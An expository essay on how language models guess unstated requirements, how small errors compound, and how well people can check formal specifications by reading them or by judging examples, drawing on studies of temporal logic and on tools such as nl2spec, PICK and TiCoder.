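Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements, twenty for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements for a job. They checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 against all twenty, and counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of the outputs met it. The models guessed the unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather.

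The guesses were also unstable. How well a model met unstated requirements varied with the rest of the prompt, more than twice as much as it did for stated ones. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. An update to GPT-4o within three months of its release made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Developers rarely test for requirements they never wrote down, so they can easily miss such changes.

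Those models are now old, but later ones still have the problem. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios, each a request to a simulated phone. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone must connect to the earphones and also send the full sound to both sides. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure depends heavily on selection, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The differences between versions are more informative, though selection may have affected them too. Newer versions were not reliably better at guessing, since GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 33.7%.

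The most demanding test is *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, and often none, but an agent can discover the others from the project's code and records or by running experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol completed 64.1% of the tasks when the instruction stated all five requirements, and 10.9% at the first attempt with the partial instruction. The scores of the eight strongest models all fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points, and the best of them, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, completed only 28.1% with the partial instruction.

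An agent completed a task only if it met all five requirements, which is a harsh standard. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence rather than missing information. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and in 21, the agent changed nothing even though its own test output showed the violation. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence, instead of as the complete specification, raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points.

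### Three kinds of gap

Better models could have avoided many of these failures. Whether they can fill a particular gap in a specification depends on where the missing information can be found.

Some gaps in a specification can be filled from convention or context. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The owner doesn't mention that each order must be charged only once, but every customer expects it, and the logs show that the payments that timed out had usually gone through. A sufficiently capable model can infer this requirement without asking. Gaps of this kind close as models improve, and the results above show that there is still plenty of room for improvement.

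Only the user can settle other gaps, such as which reading of "remove duplicates" they mean. A model can learn the more common reading and follow it, but the result will be wrong for everyone who meant something else. When people are almost evenly split, as the requirements engineers were over "if", a more capable model would hardly guess better, but one with more information might. If the model's input shows that the list holds customers and that the file is called "bought once", convention can settle the gap. The number of gaps left for the user therefore depends on the information the model has as well as on its capability.

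Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. They found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. Most of the rest presumably had to come from the user.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing information on 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software for 6% of the tasks when it had only the client's first request and the accompanying files, 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements. Some of the missing details were arbitrary, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take, so no model can deduce them if the files don't contain them.

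The remaining gaps have no agreed answer. Suppose a company's rule offers free delivery "in North America". That might mean the United States and Canada, or those two and Mexico, or all 23 countries from Canada to Panama, including the Caribbean islands. The United Nations' statisticians use a region called "Northern America" that leaves Mexico out. A better model can list these definitions, but it can't find out which is correct, because none is, so somebody has to adopt one. If the rule also binds other people, such as customers in Mexico, what its author privately meant may not settle the matter for them.

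All three kinds look alike in the finished code. Unless the machine reports it, a reader cannot tell whether a list of three country codes follows a convention, reflects the user's wish or is an arbitrary pick.

### Many small guesses

A long description can leave dozens of details open, and small error rates add up. Suppose there are 40 such details and the machine guesses each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 0.45, so more than half of the translations would contain at least one mistake.

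| Chance of guessing each detail right | Chance that all 40 are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 4 |
| 95% | 13% | 2 |
| 98% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.04 |

A 98% success rate is generous for present models. Yang and colleagues used it as the threshold for a successful guess, and most unstated requirements fell short of it. The 1977 prototype had a similar rate on its message example. If a machine fills 60 of every 61 gaps correctly, a description with 61 independent gaps would come out entirely right about 36% of the time.

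Real errors are seldom independent. If each of the 40 details still has a 98% chance of being right, a translation contains 0.8 mistakes on average however the errors are related, but the share of perfect translations can range from 20% to 98%. It is 98% if the details in a translation are always all right or all wrong, and 20% if no translation ever contains more than one mistake. If the details come in eight groups of five, and each group is right or wrong as a whole, independently of the others, 85% of translations are perfect and the faulty ones contain more than five mistakes on average.

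This kind of grouping is likely because one misunderstanding can decide several details. A machine that assumes the American date format for a British user will misread every date field. In the results of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol's successes and failures were grouped in this way. It met 48.8% of the individual requirements at its first attempt. If the five requirements in each task had been independent and equally hard, it would have completed about 3% of the tasks, but it completed 10.9%.

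Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The requests were fully specified, so the errors were not bad guesses about intent, but they compounded in the same way. The agents completed 95% of individual requests. Multiplied over 20 requests, that rate predicts that 36% of chains would have no mistakes, and 39% had none. Including chains whose mistakes the agents had repaired by the end raises the figure to 51%. Requests that built on faulty code failed about twice as often as those that built on sound code, so a chain with one mistake tended to collect more. This doesn't lower the chance of a flawless chain, which never has faulty code to build on.

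Different models also tend to fail on the same work. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. Each group contained about 45 chains, where Cuadron and Gupta would have expected fewer than one if the agents' failures had been independent. A person who takes a doubtful translation to a second model may therefore get the same mistake back.

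## Checking the translation by reading it

A second model may repeat the first one's mistake, but the person can still read the precise form and judge whether it matches what they want. Researchers who work with formal specifications have often assumed that people can do this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed a decade of papers on temporal logic and found 25 that claimed the specifications were understandable to people. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being easy to interpret.

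### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and his colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the claim on 62 adults recruited from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw a grid map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification of how the blue team's robots could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red robots. Participants had to judge whether blue would win under every plan the specification permitted. Everyone had the same intent, that blue should win, so a specification was too loose if it permitted a losing plan.

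The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that handles measured quantities and time limits. In this logic, `F[0,20] at_flag` requires a robot to be at the flag at some moment within 20 steps, so a robot that reached the flag in time but never came home would satisfy it.

Participants judged 30 cases each, drawn at random from a pool of 60. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so people did learn something from the specifications. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

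Participants were also more likely to approve a specification than to reject it, both when it was valid and when it wrongly allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan, although the question was whether every permitted plan would win. They reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and saw a similar pattern, in which people had more trouble recognizing that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one. This bias makes loose specifications, which are already harder to notice, even easier to miss.

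The specification appeared as a formula in some cases, as a paraphrase in words with one condition per line in others, and as a decision tree in the rest. Participants preferred the words, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Unfamiliar symbols therefore don't explain the poor results, and a key to the symbols is apparently not enough for a task like this.

Accuracy was weakly correlated with familiarity with formal methods (0.28). Familiarity had a clearer effect on confidence. The 13 participants who counted as familiar were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right. Someone who hires an expert to read a specification therefore can't use the expert's confidence to decide which judgments to trust.

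The rule sets were at most a paragraph long, far shorter than those of a real system, which suggests that real reviews would go worse. But the task also required planning, because a participant could understand every rule and still overlook a losing route on the map. Checking a postcondition for "remove duplicates" takes much less planning. The participants had also never practised the task, and even people who work on formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues do not present 45% as a forecast for people who check real robots.

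### Making readers work out examples

In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge specifications better when they first have to construct examples of permitted behaviour. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged ten specifications each as valid or invalid, so random guessing would average 50% correct.

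Two of the three groups had to draw paths on the map before they answered, while the control group answered without drawing any. To approve a specification, they had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won. To reject it, they needed only one path that obeyed the rules and lost. For one of the two drawing groups, the software did not accept any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
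|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. Every group beat chance, but the differences between groups were not significant. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of ten points. Participants who drew paths also spent about twice as long on the task.

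The rise from 45% to 65% overstates the improvement, because a random guess is more likely to be right with two options than with three. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 18% of the answers with three options and about 30% with two. Excluding the people who gave up may also have raised the later score.

The drawings suggest where people went wrong. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules they were meant to illustrate. Some were careless sketches drawn just to move on, but others came from misreading the rules, such as being off by one step on a time limit. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than others to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to find three permitted ways to win, but missed the permitted way to lose. However, the follow-up does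 not confirm the general tendency to approve, because accuracy on valid and invalid specifications did not differ significantly this time.

One participant described a better method, which searches directly for looseness in the specification. The participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. If the robot could find no way to be caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs train them to find loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

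### What trained readers get wrong

Greenman and colleagues began their surveys after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic in a talk. Two of the team noticed it, but the speaker and the rest of the audience, who knew something of the logic, did not. The team then asked students in a university logic course, and 29 researchers with experience of the logic, to translate between formulas and English in both directions. When participants put short formulas into English, 23% and 24% of the answers were wrong in the two student groups, and 15% among the researchers. When they wrote formulas from English sentences, 47% were wrong in both student groups, and 28% among the researchers.

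Reading therefore produced about half as many errors as writing. This counts against the premise that judging a precise text takes as much understanding as writing one. But misreading about one in seven short formulas is still a lot for researchers who use the logic.

Many of the misreadings concerned "until". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, use this rule as an example:

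```
not(cookie) until homework-done
```

If a child never does the homework and never gets a cookie, the formula is false, because `until` requires the homework to be done eventually. Most parents would probably say that the child had kept to the rule. About half of the students in one group and 9 of the 11 in another missed the requirement that the homework be done. Other readers wrongly think that the first part must stop being true when the second becomes true, so that the child has to get a cookie as soon as the homework is done. The formula allows the child to go without one forever.

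Readers also added "always" where the formula did not have it. `Red => X(X(X(Red)))`, where X means "in the next state", means only that if the red light is on at the start of the trace, it must be on three steps later. Several students and researchers took it as a rule for every moment. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended the surveys to a version of the logic for traces that end, and again found mistakes among experts.

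### Formal languages that look like English

One response to these difficulties is to design a formal language whose sentences look like ordinary ones, in the hope that readers will correctly guess each sentence's formal meaning without studying the language.

In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested this on HanforPL, a set of English sentence patterns for requirements. They showed 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, diagrams of signals switching on and off over time, and asked whether each diagram satisfied a given sentence. Participants with no training in the language answered 75% of the 68 questions correctly, and those with some training answered 79% correctly, a difference that was not significant. Random guessing would give 50%.

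Much of the error came from a few phrases. One pattern reads "once R becomes satisfied, it holds for at least S time units". Suppose the minimum is two seconds, and R is on from the start but goes off after one second. Under the formal meaning, the sentence is true, because R never changed from off to on. On four questions about signals already on at the start, between 11% and 17% of answers were correct. Scores so far below chance show that readers mostly agreed on a meaning other than the formal one, rather than guessing. Training in logic hardly helped, since at most 20% of the people who had it answered any of the four correctly.

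Another phrase, "holds after at most", had different formal meanings in different patterns. "R holds after at most 2 seconds" requires R to stay on from then onwards, whereas "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds" is satisfied if S comes on briefly. About 90% of answers matched the formal meaning of the conditional sentence, but only 53% matched the formal meaning of the first. The designers had introduced the inconsistency by accident, and a reader could not have discovered it from the wording.

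Some participants again misunderstood "if". Given the rule "if R holds, then S holds as well", 36% of participants thought that S holding without R broke it. Participants with more experience in formal logic scored much higher overall (a correlation of 0.65), while experience in requirements engineering made no significant difference.

The 75% understates how well people would understand everyday requirements, because Henkel and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult phrases. On the simplest pattern, which requires R to hold at all times, 99% of the answers were correct. The study did not compare the language with formulas, so it can't show how much the English wording helped. The wording also carries a risk, because readers who would look up `U` in a formula may not think to look up "once".

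Astrogator, a system for checking programs written by language models, uses a more recent formal language of this type. The programs are in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. The user reads a formal query that resembles English and confirms that it expresses their intent, and a verifier then compares the program with the query.

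Someone reviewing a query written at the level of the original request doesn't need to know many of the details that a reviewer of the program would. To install the Python package numpy for the whole system, for example, a program must use a particular installer and the name `python3-numpy` on Debian, a version of Linux, while several other combinations of installer and name work on Red Hat's version. The query may still leave out things the user cares about, and Councilman and colleagues expect that it may be looser than the user's intent. A request to create a file, for instance, usually doesn't specify who should own it.

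On 21 tasks, Astrogator's verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures don't measure whether users can easily understand a query and confirm that it matches their intent. The paper asserts that they can, and the HanforPL results are a reason to test that assertion.

### Pairing phrases with pieces of the formula

Another approach keeps the formula but breaks it into pieces that the user can check one at a time. In *nl2spec*, by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, a language model translates a sentence into linear temporal logic and lists the phrase that each piece of the formula came from. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs, and the model translates the sentence again using the corrected list.

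Their main example is the sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds". The expert who supplied it and the tool produced these formulas, in which `U` means "until", `|` means "or" and `G` means "always":

```
expert:  (a U b) | G a
tool:    a U (b | G a)
```

Cosler and colleagues treat the different brackets as an ambiguity that a human has to resolve. The user edits the pair for "a holds until b holds" so that its formula is `(a U b)`, brackets included, and the tool then produces the expert's formula.

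But the two formulas mean the same thing. The tool's formula requires a to hold up to some moment, at which either b holds or a holds from then on. If b holds at that moment, then a has held until b, which satisfies the left half of the expert's formula. If a holds from that moment on, then a holds throughout, since it also held before, and this satisfies the right half. Conversely, any trace that satisfies either half of the expert's formula also satisfies the tool's. No example can distinguish the two formulas, so the tool's translation was already faithful to what the expert meant. A person checking by eye can easily mistake the different brackets for a difference in meaning.

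Another of their examples contains a real difference. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant that b must hold either at the same step as a or at the one after it. The tool required b exactly two steps after a:

```
expert:  G(a -> (b | X b))
tool:    G(a -> X(X(b)))
```

If a holds only at step 1 and b only at step 2, the expert's formula is true and the tool's is false. If b holds only at step 3 instead, the results are reversed. To correct the translation, the user changes the formula paired with "b must hold in the next two steps" to `b | X b`. The pairing shows the user where to look, but someone who can't write temporal logic would struggle to write the correction.

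With Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, the tool translated 16 of 36 difficult sentences correctly at first, and 31 after at most three rounds of edits. The five experts in what Cosler and colleagues call a user study supplied the sentences and the correct formulas, but did not review the translations. The researchers corrected the pairs themselves, with the right answers available. The result shows that editing the pairs can steer a model to the right formula, but not that a user would notice which pair is wrong, so the claimed benefit to reviewers remains unproven. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still lists nl2spec among current best practice, but warns that such methods reduce errors in meaning without eliminating them.

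In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) also asked models to explain which phrase led to which part of a formula, and they discuss drawing formulas as timelines. They offer both as ways for non-experts to check a translation. But their experiment, with six models and 15 requirements, measured how accurate and consistent the formulas were, not whether the explanations helped anyone.

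### Translating one definition at a time

Long specifications need more structure than a list of phrases. Expecto, a system by Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, begins with an outline and then defines each term in the outline separately. One of their examples is a programming puzzle about a rectangular grid in which some cells contain walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must determine whether one bomb can destroy them all. Slightly simplified, the top level of the specification is:

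```
if possible then
  ValidPos(x, y) and WipesAll(x, y)
else
  for every r, c:  ValidPos(r, c) ==> not WipesAll(r, c)
```

A person who knows the puzzle can follow this. If the program answers yes, it must name a position inside the grid from which the bomb destroys every wall, and if it answers no, there must be no such position. Expecto then defines `ValidPos` and `WipesAll`, and finally `IsWall`, which `WipesAll` uses.

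The top level of a specification can be easy to read and look right while a definition beneath it is wrong. The puzzle numbers rows and columns from one. Lee and Heo describe a faulty `ValidPos` that counts from zero, as programs usually do, and so rejects the only cell of a one-by-one grid. The top level reads the same with either definition. Trusting the name `ValidPos` is like trusting a theorem because it is named `TheRiemannHypothesis`. In Lee and Heo's account, a solver catches the error by testing the definition against an example that came with the puzzle.

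Lee and Heo report measurements in which Expecto produced between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many correct specifications as earlier methods on programming puzzles. They also write that the structure makes it easy for people to compare a specification with the original intent, which is plausible, but they only assert it.

### Turning the formula back into words

With back-translation, the person doesn't have to read the formula. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a user who asks for a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. A small language model translated this as `F[0,300] blind_closed`, and the system restated the formula as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that it must stay closed the whole time. The model then replaced F with G, and the user accepted the new restatement.

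Ye and Yin argue that translating a formula back into a sentence is easier than translating the sentence into a formula. The original sentence may be vague or incomplete, but the formula contains definite operators, numbers and time limits that a program can put into words. In their tests on 500 requirements, checks using these restatements reached the same verdict as experts 99.5% of the time. Checks that compared the sentence directly with the formula matched the experts no more than 94.4% of the time. Strong models improved from about 89% accuracy on the first attempt to between 98% and 99.2% after feedback. Assuming the feedback spoiled no correct translations, it repaired between about four fifths and nine tenths of the wrong ones.

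Unlike the other proposals for easier reading, this one has been measured as a whole process with users, in 280 sessions that Ye and Yin report as confirming its reliability. The accuracy of the whole process also depends on how well the model carries out corrections, so it isn't a catch rate. The results seem to conflict with those of the capture-the-flag experiment, in which a paraphrase in words didn't help, but the tasks were different. The blind's owner only had to compare one sentence with another, while the players had to work out everything a set of rules allowed.

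Comparing sentences works well when the error changes the wording, such as "at some point" instead of "throughout", but it works badly when an accurate restatement omits part of what the person wants. GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists could be restated as "every number in the result is in both lists, and no number appears twice". A reader can agree with every word of this and not notice that the formula allows an empty result, because the sentence lists only what the formula requires.

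The restatement can also bring back the ambiguity that caused the mistake. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can turn `Red U Green` into "Red is on until Green is on" without revealing whether they understand it. Suppose a parent says "no cookie until the homework is done", without meaning that the homework must ever get done. A model writes the formula with `until`, which does require it, and then turns the formula back into the parent's words. The parent sees that the words match and approves a specification that is too strict.

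A model that is given the user's request may also restate what the formula was supposed to say instead of translating what it does say. *claimcheck* (Amster 2026) therefore has a model translate the formal text into English without access to the requirement. A second model, not a person, then compares the translation with the requirement. The formal text still contains descriptive names, however, so a model that reads `WipesAll` may report that the bomb destroys all the walls without working through the definition.

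A more useful restatement would include what the formula leaves open. For the common elements, it could add "the result may leave out numbers that both lists share, and it may be empty". Few people would approve that by mistake. Siu and colleagues make two other recommendations: showing reviewers examples of permitted behaviour next to the rules, and having them choose between several specifications, because asking about only one encourages them to say yes.

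## Checking the translation by judging examples

A tool can combine these two recommendations so that the reviewer never has to read a specification. It gets several candidate translations from a model, computes a case that some of them allow and others forbid, and asks the reviewer whether the case should be allowed. Each answer counts against the candidates that disagree with it. For example, someone who wants the common elements of two lists would only have to say whether an empty result is acceptable for [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10].

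Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, give an example that shows why this could help. In September 2025 GPT-5 wrote this regular expression for checking dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy:

```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

The first two digits can't go above 12 and the next two can go up to 31, so the month must come first. The pattern rejects 31-12-2026 and accepts 12-31-2026. Someone who can't read the pattern could tell from either result that it is wrong. A follow-up request to exclude impossible dates produced a much longer pattern, which, as printed, accepts `05` on its own as a complete date.

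### How PICK works

Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK for three kinds of precise form: regular expressions, linear temporal logic, and rules about who may do what in a computer system. The user types a description, and then:

1. A model writes about four candidates. For more variety, PICK can use several models, or alter a candidate to imitate a mistake that people are known to make.
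2. PICK groups candidates that have the same meaning, so it would never ask about the two bracketings that nl2spec's developers took for different readings.
3. It computes cases on which the remaining candidates differ and shows the user two at a time, since people notice features more easily when they can compare.
4. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it "unsure".
5. PICK updates its votes and eliminates candidates, and the process repeats until one candidate or none is left.

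The third step depends on set differences. Take two candidate patterns for times on a 24-hour clock:

```
A:  ([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]
B:  ([0-9]|1[0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]
```

PICK computes the set of strings that only A matches, such as 09:30, and the set that only B matches, such as 9:30. It can then show one string from each set. If A matched everything B did and more, the second set would be empty, and PICK would instead pair a string that only A matches with one that both match.

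When the user accepts a case, every candidate that allows it gets a vote in favour, and every candidate that forbids it gets a vote against. When the user rejects a case, the candidates that allow it get a vote against. The others get nothing, because a vote in favour could let a candidate win merely because the user disliked its rivals. Two votes against a candidate eliminate it, and the last one left needs at least one vote in favour to win. An answer of "unsure" has no effect.

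In early trials, a single vote was enough to eliminate a candidate, and many participants ended up with no candidates. Raising the threshold to two votes reduced the share of participants left with none by 27% on average. PICK lowers the threshold again when two candidates differ on too few cases. For example, the patterns `a*` (any number of a's) and `a+` (at least one) differ only on the empty string.

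### A run with four candidates

In an example run, the user asks for a pattern that matches Unix file paths, and the model supplies four candidates, R1 to R4.

| String | User's answer | Candidates that match | Votes against R1, R2, R3, R4 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| `../a/` | accept | R2, R4 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| `/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| `//` | reject | R1 | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

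R3 drops out after the second string, R2 after the third and R1 after the fourth. R4 remains, with three votes in its favour. The user could have reached this result without looking at any of the patterns.

The first two answers would have been enough if a single vote against a candidate had eliminated it. The two extra answers allow the method to tolerate a mistake. If the user had wrongly rejected `/a/a`, R4 would have received one vote against it and remained a candidate.

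A user can also eliminate all the candidates. The user may have misjudged a case, the model may have produced no correct candidate, or the user may want something that doesn't fit their own description. PICK then reports that no candidates are left, and the user can either change earlier answers, which may revive a candidate, or reword the description to get new candidates. PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates straight away. These answers are a second statement of what the user wants, and they don't come from the model that wrote the candidates, so they have something like the independent origin that De Millo and colleagues demanded of a specification.

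### Experiments with patterns and access rules

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people with programming experience, recruited through a website for paid research participants. Each person read descriptions of what a pattern or a set of access rules should do. In the experiment on patterns, one group of 50 chose from four candidates without help, and could also answer that none was right. A second group of 50 judged examples in PICK while seeing the candidates, and a third judged examples without seeing them. The experiment on access rules used the same three conditions, with 50 new participants in each. The table gives the share who reached the right outcome.

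| Task | Chose from list | Examples, list shown | Examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Participants who judged examples did significantly better than those who chose unaided on the strings, the dates and the accounting documents, whether or not they saw the list. On the times, only the group without the list did significantly better (p = 0.024), and on the gradebook, only the group with it did (p = 0.043). With this many comparisons, those two results are weak evidence. Neither group did significantly better on the variable names or on the firewalls and servers.

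The strings task required strings of at least two letters, made up only of a's and b's, with a b in every even position. Nineteen people in the unaided group chose a pattern that matches only strings of even length. The string `aba` exposes the mistake, because it meets the description but the pattern rejects it.

None of the four candidates for the dates was right, so the correct answer was to reject them all. Nineteen people in the unaided group chose a pattern that had swapped the long and short months. That pattern accepts 31 April and rejects 31 December, an error that is hard to see in the pattern itself but obvious from example dates. Experience didn't prevent such mistakes. Thirteen members of the unaided group said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, and none of them got both the strings and the dates right.

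The dates result probably overstates how well PICK works, however, because a participant who judged the examples carelessly would also tend to eliminate every candidate, which counted as correct on this task. In the experiment on access rules, where a right candidate was always available, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the unaided group to end up with no candidate. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test its significance. They do see an advantage in this outcome, since someone left with no candidate knows there is a problem, whereas someone who picked the wrong rules from the list may not find out until much later.

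Averaged over the seven tasks, 42% of the unaided group succeeded, compared with 64% of those who judged examples with the list and 69% of those who judged them without it. About a third of attempts failed even with PICK. The unaided group could not try the patterns on strings of their own, as a programmer normally would, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller than this difference.

The two groups that used PICK did not differ significantly on any task, although the candidates were hidden from one of them. This suggests that people's results with examples depended little on reading the precise form.

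### Novices and temporal logic

The third experiment had fifty participants, who were not expected to know any temporal logic. They judged traces of a panel with red, green and blue lights and never saw a formula. People trained in the logic had written the candidate formulas, some correct and some mistaken, for the same descriptions in the earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues.

One description was "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later", which translates to `G(Red => F(Blue))`. Another candidate left out the G, so it applied only to the first step. Suppose red first comes on at step 2 and blue never comes on. This trace satisfies the candidate without the G but not the correct formula. A novice can reject the trace by reading only the description.

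The novices reached the right formula in 56% of attempts, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people who wrote formulas in the two earlier studies. The difference comes mainly from one of the three descriptions, "red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". On the other two, the novices did not differ significantly from either trained group.

The comparison also favours the novices, because they always had a correct formula among their candidates, while the trained people had to write one. It therefore doesn't show that novices with PICK understand the logic better than trained people. But picking a formula at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time, so the results show that many people can find a faithful translation in a language they presumably couldn't write. That is strong evidence against the premise that judging a translation takes the understanding needed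 to write it, at least for short descriptions and ready-made candidates.

The novices who succeeded needed a median of 8 judgments with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. The number of judgments doesn't grow in proportion to the number of candidates, because each answer counts for or against all of them. But a busy user may not be willing to answer 14 questions about one sentence.

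### Using tests as the examples

TiCoder, which Lahiri helped build, applies the same idea to Python programs. A model writes programs and tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every program on every test, picks a test on which the programs disagree, and asks the user whether the expected output is right.

Lahiri gives the example request "Find the shared elements from two lists". In the first test, the proposed output for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] is [2,3], and the user accepts it. This doesn't settle whether to keep repeated elements, because neither list has any. In the second test, the proposed output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] is [2,2]. The user rejects it, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep both 2s.

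The best question divides the remaining programs evenly. If 50 of 100 programs pass a test and 50 fail it, either answer removes half of them, but if 99 pass and one fails, the more likely answer may remove only one. TiCoder scores each test by dividing the smaller group by the larger, which gives 1 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. With even splits, seven answers could reduce 100 programs to one.

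In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. (Lahiri later described all 15 as professional developers.) Each participant did three tasks, each with five programs, one right and four wrong. On one task they received the five programs without help. On another they first said whether two tests were right, and on the third they saw only the inputs of two tests and supplied the outputs.

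Participants evaluated the programs correctly 40% of the time without help, 84% after judging tests and 64% after supplying outputs. Only the rise to 84% was significant. Those who judged tests still had three or four programs to choose from, so having fewer options doesn't explain much of the gain. They also rated the work as less demanding and took no longer. But the researchers had selected tasks for which the model wrote useful tests, and the sample was small.

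A yes-or-no question about a proposed output is easier than an open question, but it can also lead people to accept the model's mistake. One task was to find the smallest number missing from the sorted list [1,2,4,6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had proposed 3, some people might have approved that as well.

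A user's mistake also does more harm in TiCoder than in PICK, because one wrong answer removes every correct program. The researchers therefore consider it essential to let users skip tests they are unsure about.

### When no candidate is right

Judging examples can lead to a faithful translation only if the model has written one. Fakhoury and colleagues measured this limit with a simulated user that always answered correctly, based on the reference solution to each problem. On a collection of 427 short Python problems, GPT-4's top-ranked program was right 67% of the time without any questions, 82% after one question about a test, and 84% after five. The maximum possible was 87%, because none of the 100 programs GPT-4 wrote for each of the remaining problems was right. For a much smaller model on HumanEval, the limit was 44%.

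Those models are old, and a current one would write a correct candidate more often. Prasad and colleagues argue that better models make PICK more useful, since users can spend their effort choosing between plausible readings instead of rejecting obvious errors. That holds only if the candidates represent different readings. Richter and Papadakis found that ten programs from one model often behaved identically and failed the tests. If every candidate for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, no example can distinguish them, and the person who wanted [1,3,4] is never asked about that reading.

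PICK has some protection against this. When only one candidate is left, it can still show one case that the candidate allows and one that it forbids. Users can add or edit examples, and the model can suggest some of its own. These extra cases help only if they happen to involve the right detail. For example, the date 22-04-2012 shows whether a pattern puts the day or the month first, but 10-10-2012 doesn't, because it fits both orders.

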